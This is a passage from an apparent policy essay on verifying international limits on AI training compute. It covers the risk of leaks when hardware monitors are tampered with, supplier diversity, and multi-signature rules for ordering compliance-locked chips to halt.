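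A reasonable reply is that defeating hardware takes more people, and each of them could talk. People had to make, transport and unpack thousands of dummies. In the leak model from earlier, five people who each have a 1% chance per year of exposing a secret run together have about a 10% chance of exposing it within two years. If disabling the taps and meters takes another 15 people, the chance rises to 33%. Adding hardware can therefore strengthen the human check, even if the violator disables the hardware.

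This reply is strongest for physical tampering, such as laying cables around a tap in many halls. It is weaker for software attacks, because a small team that finds one flaw could use it against thousands of identical devices. Cankaya notes that attackers could practice in secret on a copy of the equipment. They could do this in a government laboratory with staff chosen for loyalty. If each of the 20 people had a 0.1% chance per year of talking, the chance of a leak within two years would be about 4%.

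Designers can make shared failures less likely. Cankaya wants different suppliers to make the processors inside each tap, so that one flaw doesn't defeat them all. Cankaya also wants at least three separate systems to evaluate the evidence, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. The same principle applies to staff. If the person who reseals the meters also schedules the jobs, one bribe could defeat both checks, so the people who do these two tasks should work for different companies.

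### Who can order a halt

A system that can reliably stop a forbidden training run can also stop a legitimate one. A government could use such a system to punish a company for criticism or to shut down a rival country's datacenters in a crisis. Monitoring alone is also risky because whoever collects the records learns which companies and countries have the most computing capacity. Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate information and power. They would limit verification to large-scale computing and use methods that keep the operator's data confidential.

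The danger is greatest with compliance-locked chips, because whoever controls the permissions can disable the chips remotely. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. For example, five officials from different organizations might each hold a key, and a halt order would take effect only if at least three of them signed it.

Suppose each official has a 10% chance of supporting a wrongful halt and a 10% chance of blocking a justified one, and they decide independently.

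| Signatures required | Wrongful halt goes ahead | Justified halt fails |
|---|---|---|
| The only official | 10% | 10% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring everyone to agree almost eliminates abuse but lets any one of them block the system. The draft treaty has this problem, because its council would have to agree unanimously even to inspect a suspected site. Requiring three of five officials to agree is a better compromise, but only if the officials are independent. If one government can dismiss three of them, it effectively controls the three keys required.

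The designers also have to decide what happens when the officials can't agree or can't be reached. If the chips keep running until a halt order arrives, a violator can block the order by cutting the connection. If the chips stop whenever permission expires, officials can shut down a datacenter by doing nothing, and so can a hacker who blocks their messages. One solution would be to make permissions last several weeks and have a separate emergency order, which would also need three signatures.

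Site staff could add a safeguard if one of them had to carry out the order, for example by switching off a hall's power. A facility engineer who received an order with only two valid signatures could refuse it and report whoever sent it. But an engineer loyal to the violator could also refuse a valid order, which is what a remote lock is meant to prevent. It might be sensible to give site staff a short, fixed time to comply before the lock takes effect.

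Baker and colleagues also describe a milder arrangement, in which the inspected state would issue the permissions for its own chips using a small set of machines, and outside inspectors would monitor those machines' communications. The inspectors would learn how many chips had permission to run but could not switch them off. A state might accept this much more readily, but stopping a forbidden run would depend on its own government or on the people who operate the site.
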